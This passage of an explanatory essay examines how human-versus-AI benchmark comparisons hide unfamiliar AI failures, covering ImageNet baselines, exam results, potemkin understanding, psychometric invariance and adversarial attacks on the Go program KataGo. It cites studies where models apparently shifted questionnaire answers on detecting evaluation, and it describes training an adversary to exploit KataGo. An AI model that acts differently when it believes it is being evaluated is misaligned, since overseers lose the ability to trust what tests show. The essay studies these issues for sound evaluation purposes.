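# How comparing AI with human experts distorts the evaluation of its failures

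## What it means to say an AI matches or beats a human

Researchers test AI systems mostly with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that anyone can compare different systems. ImageNet, a well-known example, is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that people sorted by hand into over 20,000 categories. A yearly contest used a thousand of those categories. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every team trained its program on the same images, and the organisers scored every program on the same unseen ones. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017.

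Whether 2.25% is impressive depends on how hard the photographs are, so evaluators often add a *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI, and drawing them from a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. But Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that researchers tend to use whoever is easy to get, such as graduate students or their own collaborators, so the meaning of "human-level" changes with the benchmark and the sample. An AI is called *superhuman* if it scores above the best human baseline on a stated measure, but that score doesn't show how it handles cases outside the test.

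A *failure mode* is a recurring type of mistake that people can describe and look for, such as reading a handwritten 7 as a 1. An *error profile* is a record of which cases a system gets wrong and what wrong answers it gives, rather than how many errors it makes. Two students with the same mark have different error profiles if one cannot do fractions and the other cannot do geometry.

### The AI as a contestant

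The *competitor framing* is the habit of judging an AI as a human's rival. Both take the same test, each gets one score, and the higher score wins.

In games, saying that an AI beat a human means that it won the match. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov over six games in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. The rules define winning, so a match closely measures the ability it is meant to test. However, researchers later built opponents that beat top Go programs but lost to human amateurs.

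Image recognition has no head-to-head matches, so Olga Russakovsky and colleagues constructed one for the ImageNet contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). They built a web page where a person could pick five labels for a photograph from a list of a thousand, with thirteen sample pictures beside each label. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the five. One annotator practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% of them wrong, a figure that became the human error rate. GoogLeNet, the neural network that won the 2014 contest, got 6.8% wrong on the same images. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% of a smaller set wrong.

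Within months, a Microsoft team reported an error of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) and described it as the first published case of surpassing humans on this challenge. The margin over one diligent person was 0.16 of a percentage point. The labels are not that exact. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the contest's validation images and found about 12% of the original labels incorrect. The Microsoft team warned that its result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. Eleven years later, *Introduction to Computer Vision* still gives about 5% for "a trained human" and still mentions "super-human" performance, though it credits a later network as the first to achieve it.

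Professional exams are convenient for comparing AI with humans because human scores already exist. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that its language model showed "human-level performance" on most of the exams it took, and that it passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for US lawyers, in the top 10% of test takers. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez points out that this ranking relied on February sittings, where many candidates are repeating an exam they failed in July. Compared with a July group, GPT-4 fell below the 69th percentile overall and to about the 48th on the essays.

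Such quibbles mattered less with later models. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave recent models 980 questions from mock exams for financial analysts, and six models passed all three levels. A headline in the magazine Reason, *AI is already beating human doctors in medical tests* (2026), presents AI and doctors as competitors. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a contest that the company Mercor ran between AI models and 12 licensed accountants on four month-end tasks. The accountants averaged about 37%, while the best models scored at or near 100%. One of those models, Claude Opus 5, did so on all 20 attempts, each in under ten minutes.

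### Three claims in one phrase

"Human-level" can mean that a system scores as high as people do, has the same ability, or fails in the same cases. A test score is direct evidence only of the first.

In 2024, after the journal *Nature* ran a headline saying that AI now beats humans at basic tasks, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?* that a benchmark with "reading comprehension" in its name need not test reading comprehension in general. François Chollet gives an extreme case in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he notes that developers can look at the puzzles in a human intelligence test, work out the abstract solution themselves, and write it into a program. The program's score then reflects the developers' intelligence rather than its own. A low score can also mislead about ability. A child may fail a test of whether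 she understands what other people believe because she misunderstands the wording of the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same caution to models, whose scores can depend on things like the format of the prompt.

An AI can match human experts' average score while failing on different questions. Suppose a test has 50 short sums, like 7 + 5, and 50 long multiplications, like 4,387 × 962. System A misses only ten multiplications and System B misses only ten sums, so both score 90 out of 100. A group of human experts also averages 90, with its mistakes on the long multiplications, as is usual for people. Both systems are "human-level", but only A fails where a person would. A shopkeeper who needs only short sums will get no errors from A and one in five from B, and he cannot tell from the score which system he has bought. B's mistakes are *unfamiliar failures*, errors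 that a competent human in the same role would almost never make.

In the ImageNet study, GoogLeNet and the first human annotator had similar error rates, 6.8% and 5.1%, but mostly failed on different images. Both failed on 30 of the 1,500 images. The published error rates imply that the network alone failed on about 72 more and the human alone on about 46, so both failed on only a fifth of the roughly 148 images that at least one of them got wrong. They also made different kinds of mistake. Russakovsky and colleagues attributed 22 of the network's errors, and none of the human's, to small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower. The human made 28 errors on fine distinctions between similar categories (the contest includes more than 120 breeds of dog), while the network made 7.

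The two human annotators made few of the same errors either. On the 204 images that both labelled, they shared 5 errors and made 25 separately. A "human error profile" therefore has to mean the kinds of mistake people are prone to, such as confusing two breeds of terrier, rather than a list of items that everybody misses. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for comparing AI with human cognition, scores error patterns separately from accuracy and response time, giving a 1 if the errors are human-like on every benchmark and a 0 if they are on none. But it then adds the three scores into one number.

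### How the comparison could hide failures

The case against the competitor framing can now be put as an argument in four steps.

1. Human tests sample what is hard for humans.
2. The comparison reports an average.
3. Readers fill in the untested cases with a human error profile.
4. So evaluators neither look for nor expect failures outside that profile.

An exam question that every candidate answers correctly cannot separate strong candidates from weak ones, so bar examiners have no reason to test whether future lawyers can count the letters in a word. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe human tests as instruments calibrated to a particular population. A test can still produce a score outside that population, but the score may not mean the same thing.

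Not every benchmark works like an exam, though. Nobody chose ImageNet's photographs for being hard for people, which is why they include the ant. Some newer benchmarks choose tasks that models fail. Mercor's accounting tasks began as attempts to stump models. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter explain in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) that the makers of that benchmark rejected any question a leading model could already answer. This weakens the first step less than it seems to, because the contributors were still writing graduate-level questions, and removing the ones that models pass does not add any that are easy for people.

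An average score can hide large differences in performance between subjects or categories, whatever the questions are. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, has 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions. Sühr and colleagues observe that with a simple average, a model that is good at law can outrank one that is much better at chemistry. On ImageNet, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry from 2012 to 2014 had achieved in each category. The average accuracy was 94.6%, and 121 categories had perfect accuracy, but accuracy in the hardest category was only 59%.

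Averages hide weak spots in human results too. The AI case differs in the third step, a claim about psychology on which the argument depends most. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) tested that claim directly. The researchers gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. The chatbot did better overall, 82% against 67%, but its successes did not correlate with how hard people found the problems. The researchers then paid other participants to predict either a random person's answers or the chatbot's. Both groups expected fewer correct answers on the problems that people find hard, so people do project human difficulty onto a machine, though the effect was about half as strong for the chatbot. ChatGPT 3.5 is now obsolete, but the finding is about how people make predictions.

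In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected nearly 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations of a model after seeing it answer one question. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change how people expected it to do on the other. People drew conclusions only about questions they thought were related.

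People may trust a model with related tasks that it cannot do. For example, a model might be able to do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. Hardly any person has that gap, so a user who sees the model solve multivariable problems trusts it with single-variable ones too, and gets wrong answers. He would not have given calculus problems to a weaker model that could only do arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any two models that are neither perfect nor useless, where one gets right everything the other does, there is a way of choosing questions for each model that gives the better model the worse record in use. In their data on GPT-4-generation models, people became overconfident about the largest models, which then did worse where mistakes had serious consequences.

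The main objection comes from Romero and colleagues, who argue that human and AI errors do correlate once researchers find a good measure of difficulty. They cite addition problems, anagrams, and software tasks on which models succeed less often the longer the job takes a person. If that is generally true, it is reasonable to guess that an AI's errors on untested problems will follow a human pattern. Researchers still dispute how often and how badly that guess fails, and results from one early chatbot on one set of school problems cannot settle the question.

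The fourth step also doesn't follow by logic alone. An evaluator can compare an AI with humans and still look for odd failures. Russakovsky and colleagues inspected the network's errors by hand in the same paper that reported the 5.1% figure. The step therefore depends on such inspections being rare and on readers not asking for them. When people do see an odd failure, they may overreact. In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. The answers were all equally useless, but some were more bizarre than others. Of the parents who saw the bizarre answers, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones.

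### A different complaint about the same habit

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, also objects to contests between solo AIs and solo humans. It calls the practice the "Replacement Paradigm", in which researchers treat a problem as solved once a system working alone beats the human baseline.

Part of their complaint is social. Developers build systems to do well on the benchmarks they have, and benchmarks that reward doing a task in a person's place push them towards substitutes for human labour, which are likely to lower wages and increase inequality. This would be just as troubling if the scores fully showed how the systems fail.

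Kulveit and colleagues' remaining points, about what solo tests miss, are the ones relevant to hidden failures. Such tests seldom measure whether a system asks a clarifying question or admits that it is unsure. They also miss dangers that arise only when a person and an AI act together, as when a malicious person uses a model to help design a weapon. Kulveit and colleagues would therefore test human–AI teams as well, while keeping solo tests for cases like driverless cars. They do not argue that comparison with humans conceals errors no human would make, so their paper is not evidence for the four-step argument. The closest they come is citing an earlier finding that the most accurate AI can make a worse teammate because people struggle to predict it.

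### Why the comparison persists

Cost is one reason evaluators run contests between AI and humans. Kulveit and colleagues concede that recruiting and measuring people is far slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed dataset. A contest needs people only once, if at all, because later researchers can reuse the baseline, as they did with one annotator's 5.1%. Evaluators also fall back on contests when a more ambitious design fails. Barton reports that Mercor set out to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models scored perfectly on their own, leaving no room for improvement, so the company compared them with unassisted humans instead.

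The other reason is that the comparison makes a score meaningful to people. Almost everyone understands "better than the accountants", even if they don't know how good a score of 97.6% on the second level of a financial analysts' exam is. Romero and colleagues defend human reference points because policy-makers and the public have an intuition for what humans can and cannot do, and need some way to judge which jobs AI might take over and what risks it brings. They would keep the comparison but repair it by rating each question according to the share of the world's population that could answer it. But the third step of the argument relies on the same intuition. People find "It passed the bar exam" meaningful because they know what else a person who passed it can do.

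## What a passed human exam shows about a model

A forty-question biology exam covers a tiny fraction of what examiners could ask, yet a good mark is decent evidence that a student understands the subject. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this is because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. A student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs to see only one to notice the mistake. Whether a short exam works equally well for a language model depends on how models misunderstand things.

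### Why a few questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a *concept* as a set of rules for deciding what counts as an example of something. "Haiku" and "prime number" are concepts, while Abraham Lincoln's year of birth is a fact. An *interpretation* of a concept is a function that assigns 1 to everything regarded as an example and 0 to everything else. Exactly one interpretation, *c*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of all interpretations that people can hold, which consists of *c* and every human misunderstanding. Let *M* be the corresponding set for language models.

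A *keystone set* is a small set of questions that no human could answer correctly without understanding the concept. Formally, it is a set *S*, with no superfluous questions, such that any interpretation in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of *S* agrees with *c* everywhere.

A person who passes therefore shows understanding. Suppose Anna answers every question in *S* correctly. Her interpretation belongs to *H* because she is human, and it agrees with *c* on *S*, so it must be *c* by the definition of *S*.

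*S* can be small because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Suppose there are 20 such misunderstandings. Each leads to a wrong answer on at least one question, or it would not be a misunderstanding. If an exam includes one such question for each, anyone who answers them all correctly has none of the 20 misunderstandings. So 20 questions are enough, even if there are millions of possible questions. If people could misunderstand the concept in any way at all, the exam would have to include every possible question, because a student could be wrong about only the one left out.

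### How a model can pass and still be wrong

For a model, the proof breaks down at the words "because she is human". Mancoridis and colleagues state that keystone sets work for models if *M* equals *H*, but the proof only requires *M* to lie within *H*, meaning that models have no misunderstandings that humans can't have. The model's interpretation then belongs to *H* too, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Even if models can have other misunderstandings, the test fails only if one of these gives the right answer to every question in *S*.

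Mancoridis and colleagues call the result *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A model has potemkin understanding when it answers a keystone set correctly but lacks the understanding that those answers would indicate in a human.

Suppose people misunderstand prime numbers in only two ways. Some count 1 as prime, and others think every odd number above 1 is prime.

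| | Is 1 prime? | Is 7 prime? | Is 9 prime? | Is 10 prime? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interpretation | no | yes | no | no |
| Person who counts 1 as prime | **yes** | yes | no | no |
| Person who thinks odd numbers above 1 are prime | no | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model | no | yes | no | **yes** |

The questions about 1 and 9 form a keystone set, since each reveals one of the human misunderstandings. The model answers both correctly but calls 10 prime. A question about 10 would reveal the model's misunderstanding, but an examiner who writes for people has no reason to ask it, because every person in the table answers it correctly.

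A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same pool. But its score is doubtful evidence of how well it will do other work that uses the same concepts, which is what most people want to know.

### Defining a concept and using it

To find out whether real models have such misunderstandings, Mancoridis and colleagues looked for concepts that a model could define but not use. They chose definitions because they assumed that a person who can clearly define a concept, such as a haiku, understands it.

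They asked seven models, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts. Twelve were literary techniques, nine came from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and eleven were psychological biases. The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly, using three kinds of task:

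- **Classifying:** deciding whether something is an example, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme).
- **Generating:** writing a new example that meets extra conditions.
- **Editing:** changing something so that it becomes an example or stops being one, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then used words that did not rhyme when writing in that scheme. When the researchers asked whether the words rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

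The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The rates for generating and editing are ordinary failure rates, but the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that 1 would mean chance, since someone who guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them wrong. The models got about 27% of those questions wrong.

The results varied a lot between subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when generating or editing examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory. These results are rough because each comes from eleven responses or fewer.

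A second procedure needed no human graders. The researchers asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of the 32 concepts, then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether what it had written was an example. The overall incoherence score was 0.22, which is also doubled, so the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

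They then gave the models questions from the MMLU benchmark. Whenever a model answered correctly, they had it write and answer five more questions about the same concept. The same model then graded each answer, along with a version in which it had been told to insert a subtle error. The grades differed from the expected grades about 31% of the time. The researchers double this rate and report it as 0.62.

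Mancoridis and colleagues argue that 0.62 is a lower bound on the true rate of potemkins, because their method doesn't count mistakes that the model wrongly approves. When a model marks its own answer wrong, either the answer or the mark is mistaken, and they count both cases as misunderstanding. But they assume that every mistake comes from a misunderstanding. In one of their examples, one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers, which makes the two people third cousins. Someone who knows what a third cousin is could still get this wrong by miscounting the generations.

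The self-contradictions are also hard to reconcile with the framework, which assigns each model one fixed interpretation of a concept. A model that writes a slant rhyme and then classifies it as not a slant rhyme has no fixed interpretation to compare with a human's.

### Whether people can use what they define

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding much. If that is common, a correct definition does not establish understanding even in people, and a model that can define a concept but not use it fails as many students do. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, saying that a teacher might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times.

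The researchers therefore tried a stricter keystone, in which a model had to define the concept and also classify several examples correctly. They then counted the concept as understood if the model answered ten further questions correctly. By that measure, the stricter keystone helped only modestly. But the standard is demanding, because a model that gets 90% of such questions right would answer all ten correctly only about 35% of the time.

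The experiment's more serious gap is that no people did the tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks aren't too hard for humans, and show examples of failures that a person who understood the concept would not make. But they chose those examples to make that point, and some of the tasks look hard. In one, the model had to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs without repeating a payoff, so that exactly the specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal (nobody could do better without someone else doing worse). I would not expect everyone who can define Pareto optimality to manage that. In another, the model had to judge whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the majority vote of three psychologists counted as the correct answer.

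The LessWrong post's claim that people would fail less often than the models is a guess, since nobody has measured how often people fail. The post also understates two of the three failure rates, because it halves all three when only the one for classifying had been doubled. A failure may also come from an *auxiliary factor*, something other than lack of the tested ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the example of a model that cannot answer in the required format but still assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

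No one seems to have published a rerun of the experiment on 2026 models, so its rates are weak evidence about them. The rates also do not transfer directly to professional exams, most of which ask candidates to apply what they know. Even so, a pass proves understanding only if the test can detect the misunderstandings the test-taker might have.

Some separate evidence suggests that models are not confined to human interpretations. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) compares how people and models extend a pattern in language to new cases. People easily extended a pattern that depended only on grammatical form, whereas the models, to the extent that they succeeded, relied on similarity of meaning. This is a difference in how they generalise, but the task is very different from a law exam.

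### The same problem in psychology

Psychologists face a similar problem when they give a test designed for one group of people to another group. They ask whether the test has *measurement invariance*, meaning that people with the same level of a trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If it doesn't, people with equal scores may have different levels of the trait.

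A simple model of a test makes this easier to check:

answer = *a* + *b* × trait + noise

The number *b*, called the *loading*, measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. If *b* differs between two groups, the question does not measure the trait equally well in both, and measurement invariance fails.

The version for exams is *differential item functioning*, in which equally able people from different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. A sum about cricket scores, for instance, may be harder for a student who has never seen cricket than for an equally good student who has. In the prime-number table, "Is 10 prime?" would be such a question, because the model fails it but passes everything else. According to *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), checking each question for this takes hundreds or even thousands of test-takers from each group.

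It is unclear what would count as the thousands of test-takers for AI. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a very few. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a model as one individual or as a whole population.

Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One item asks how far respondents agree that they are inventive and find clever ways to do things. The item's loading on open-mindedness, the trait it is supposed to measure, was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 for GPT-4. The square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, so open-mindedness explained 36% of the variation for people and about 6% for GPT-4.

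The comparison is imperfect because a hundred runs of one model are not much like 470 different people, and Sühr and colleagues had to drop 18 questions that GPT-4 answered the same way every time. A personality questionnaire also has no right answers, so its failure with GPT-4 doesn't show that a bar exam fails in the same way.

A model can get a human-looking score on a personality questionnaire for the wrong reason. Many questionnaires include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the score on one of them. A model that gives the same answer to everything will therefore score near the middle of the scale, as the average person does.

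Measurement invariance can fail between models as well. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had several models imitate people based on demographic descriptions and fill in a 44-question personality test. Between any two models, 16 to 22 of the questions had significantly different loadings. A test validated on one model may therefore need to be validated again on another.

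Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using human tests to measure human-like traits in AI and should design tests for AI instead. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists the use of benchmarks meant for humans among five assumptions that may be holding research back.

Defenders of benchmarks reply that benchmarks rank models well, whatever they measure. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set with new photographs, the models' accuracies changed but their order stayed the same. Sühr and colleagues accept this but say rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. People and models don't learn from the same data, so a person who beats a model on one test may lose to it on another that seems to measure the same thing.

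### An economics exam with red herrings

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested whether a model that can solve a problem can still solve it after a change that doesn't affect the answer. The exam had 60 unpublished graduate microeconomics problems. Akimitsu made a second version of each by adding a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but isn't needed, typically 37 words long. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times each, with and without a request for an explanation. Another AI model graded their answers against worked solutions, and a second grader agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

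The red herrings reduced accuracy from about 59% to 46%. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse, by as much as 27 percentage points, and the other improved by 0.2 points, which is well within chance. Models that reason step by step before answering lost about as much as those that don't. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points both with and without the red herrings, so the gap stayed as wide as before.

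The wrong answers looked much like the right ones, so a marker who expects confused candidates to write confused answers would have had little warning. Among models asked to explain their answers, the share of answers with correct reasoning fell from 58% without the red herring to 46% with it, but the share that followed from the stated reasoning barely changed, from 86% to 85%. On average, the models also rated the problems with red herrings as easier.

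The experiment shows that a model's correct answer to one problem can be poor evidence that it will solve another that requires exactly the same economics. It doesn't show that these failures are unlike human ones, because no people took the exam, and irrelevant information misleads students too.

### What people infer from a model's success

This matters less if people don't draw conclusions from exam results. Vafa and colleagues studied such conclusions using the *human generalization function*, which describes how a person who has seen a model's answer to one question, *y*, revises their estimate of the probability that the model will answer another question, *x*, correctly. That estimate is written *b*(*x*) before the person sees the answer to *y* and *b*(*x* | *y*) afterward.

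The survey questions came from 79 benchmark tasks. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. Given one case in which people did and one in which they didn't, it correctly picked out the case in which they did about 81% of the time, so people's inferences follow regular patterns.

Those patterns misled people about Llama-2, a model from 2023. Participants who saw it correctly calculate an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve an arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. It kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed an almost identical one. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's theory of morality, but then failed to identify which of two people had done something clearly wrong, the one who stabbed a man in the heart or the one who took away his son's games as a punishment.

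Such mistakes affect how well a model performs in practice. A benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of questions, but users choose which questions to give a model. Its accuracy in use is

Σ *h*(*x*) × *t*(*x*)

where *h*(*x*) is the share of its work that consists of question *x*, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if it answers *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In the earlier calculus example, if the user gives the stronger model equal amounts of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, it fails the single-variable third and is right 67% of the time. The weaker model, which he uses only for arithmetic, is right every time.

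Vafa and colleagues compared eight models by how well people's predictions matched what the models could do, using BERT's predictions in place of real people's. GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.569, for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely than not to be right. It came last for users who insisted on being 99% sure, but only by a small margin, since the scores in that case ranged from 0.379 to 0.392.

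Participants in the survey did not predict a person's answers, so it can't show whether people treat models and humans alike. Dreyfuss and Raux compared the two using school mathematics problems. They told participants whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, had solved one problem, and then asked what they expected on a different, hard problem. Success raised expectations more when the solved problem was harder, by a further 2.1 percentage points for a person and 1.6 for ChatGPT for every ten points of extra difficulty. People therefore took success on a hard problem as a sign of general ability in both cases, almost as strongly for ChatGPT as for a person.

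Before seeing any results, people expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that humans find harder, but only about half as strongly as they expected this of other people, partly because they thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics overall. The difference almost disappeared when Dreyfuss and Raux compared the predictions about ChatGPT with those of the participants who were most optimistic about other people.

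Experience did not reliably correct these beliefs. In another experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI, and saw the result each time. People did better on the easy problems (78% to 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% to 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to the person and the hard ones to the AI. Yet 34% of participants ended up choosing the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result suggests that making an AI seem human encourages people to judge it as they would a person.

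*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) also found that people expect an AI's abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't. But in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), the difficulty of the tasks that an AI failed mattered mainly to participants who rarely read or watched anything about AI. The third step of the argument against the competitor framing, that readers expect an AI's errors in untested cases to follow the human pattern, may therefore apply more to the general public than to people who follow the field.

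It is harder to show that exam results in particular cause misplaced trust. Sühr and colleagues warn that they do, and mention three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge penalised for citing cases an AI had made up. But they give no evidence that the lawyers trusted the AI because a model had passed the bar exam.

### What a model says and what it does

Evaluators make a similar inference when they question a model about right and wrong. If a job applicant explains clearly why it is wrong to deceive customers, an employer may take that as some evidence that she won't do it. To test whether this inference holds for models, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in practical tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and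 in some cases models with better scores tended to behave worse.

Tests designed for AI may not solve this. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports a gap between models' self-reports and their behavior, even with a questionnaire made for language models. It also cites earlier work in which models, especially more capable ones, gave more socially desirable answers as a questionnaire went on, apparently because they detected that they were being evaluated.

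People don't always live up to their stated values, so a mismatch between a model's answers and its actions is in itself a familiar failure. But when a model correctly answers whether an action would be harmful, an evaluator still has to test whether the model would take that action.

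## Average strength and worst-case strength in Go programs

In Go, unlike in law or medicine, winning the contest is the whole task. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, plays far better on average than the best professionals. But its *worst-case performance*, meaning how it does against the opponents that are hardest for it, is poor. In 2022 it lost nearly every game to a program that human beginners can beat.

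### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that sit next to each other along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points touching a group are its *liberties*. When a player fills the last liberty of an opponent's group, the whole group comes off the board. The player whose stones occupy or surround more points at the end wins.

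Sometimes a group forms a closed ring, with enemy stones trapped inside and more enemy stones outside. The two sides then race to capture each other. Suppose White's ring has eight liberties, the black stones inside have three, and the two groups share none. White needs three moves to capture the stones inside, while Black needs eight to capture the ring. White can therefore ignore five of Black's moves and still win the race, but loses if it ignores a sixth.

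KataGo's developer, David Wu, explains how the program works in Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026). A neural network takes a board position and produces its best guesses at the next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. A *tree search* then tries out the promising moves, the likely replies and the replies to those, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Programmers measure search in *visits*, each of which is one trip down the tree of possible continuations, usually ending at a new position.

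The network plays better with search than alone, and Wu uses this to train the network. KataGo plays a huge number of games against itself (*self-play*), and the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and who won. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better games to learn from.

KataGo's strength depends heavily on how much it searches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, estimated that without search, KataGo's best network of 2022 played about as well as one of Europe's top hundred players. With 4,096 visits per move, it was already much stronger than any human.

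### Why a winning record sets no limit on losses

A player's *exploitability* measures how badly the best possible opponent could beat them. Let *u*(*q*, *p*) be the probability that player *q* beats player *p* when they alternate colours. The exploitability of *p* is then

(the maximum of *u*(*q*, *p*) over every possible opponent *q*) − ½

The ½ is there because two perfect players who alternate colours would each win half the games. Exploitability ranges from 0, for a perfect player, to ½, for a player whom some opponent can beat every time.

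A record against professionals, unlike exploitability, is an average over the people who happened to play. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who always plays rock will win all 100 games of a tournament in which everyone else always plays scissors. However many such games they win, their exploitability is still ½, because anyone who plays paper beats them every time.

Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Testing a program against particular opponents can only establish a minimum, however many of them it beats. If one opponent beats KataGo in 97.3% of games, KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473.

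Self-play can leave weaknesses of this kind in place. It covers only a tiny part of the game, and if KataGo misjudges a kind of position, so does the copy it plays against. There was some reason to hope that self-play had already removed these weaknesses, because an idealised version of it provably leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, as the player keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes.

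### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

An *adversary* is a program or person that searches for inputs or moves that make a particular system fail. Wang and colleagues built one for KataGo by adapting KataGo's own training method. Their adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which was not updated during training. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. The researchers trained the adversary only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it.

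The adversary played by the normal rules of Go. It could run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it couldn't read the numbers inside the network. Because it began with random settings and would have lost every game to the full program, the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved it to later versions whenever it won often enough, then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo was allowed.

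An adversary trained this way might simply become better at Go than KataGo, which would not reveal a hidden weakness. So Wang and colleagues tracked how much computing the adversary used and checked whether ordinary players could beat it.

The first adversary exploited the way a Go game ends. The game stops when both players pass. The adversary secured one corner and left some doomed stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players normally agree to remove such stones before counting. Under the computer rules KataGo was using, an empty area that touches stones of both colours counts for neither player, so KataGo needed to capture the stones first. It passed without doing so, and the adversary then passed too and won on points.

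This trick beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search, and training the adversary took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. But it worked poorly once KataGo searched even a little, and a Go player could reasonably dismiss it as a technicality about scoring. Wang and colleagues easily fixed it by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so they trained a new one against that version.

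### The ring attack

The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. KataGo could have saved the ring by capturing the stones inside, but it played elsewhere until it was too late. Losing so many stones decided the game.

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. Its results against the original, unpatched KataGo were:

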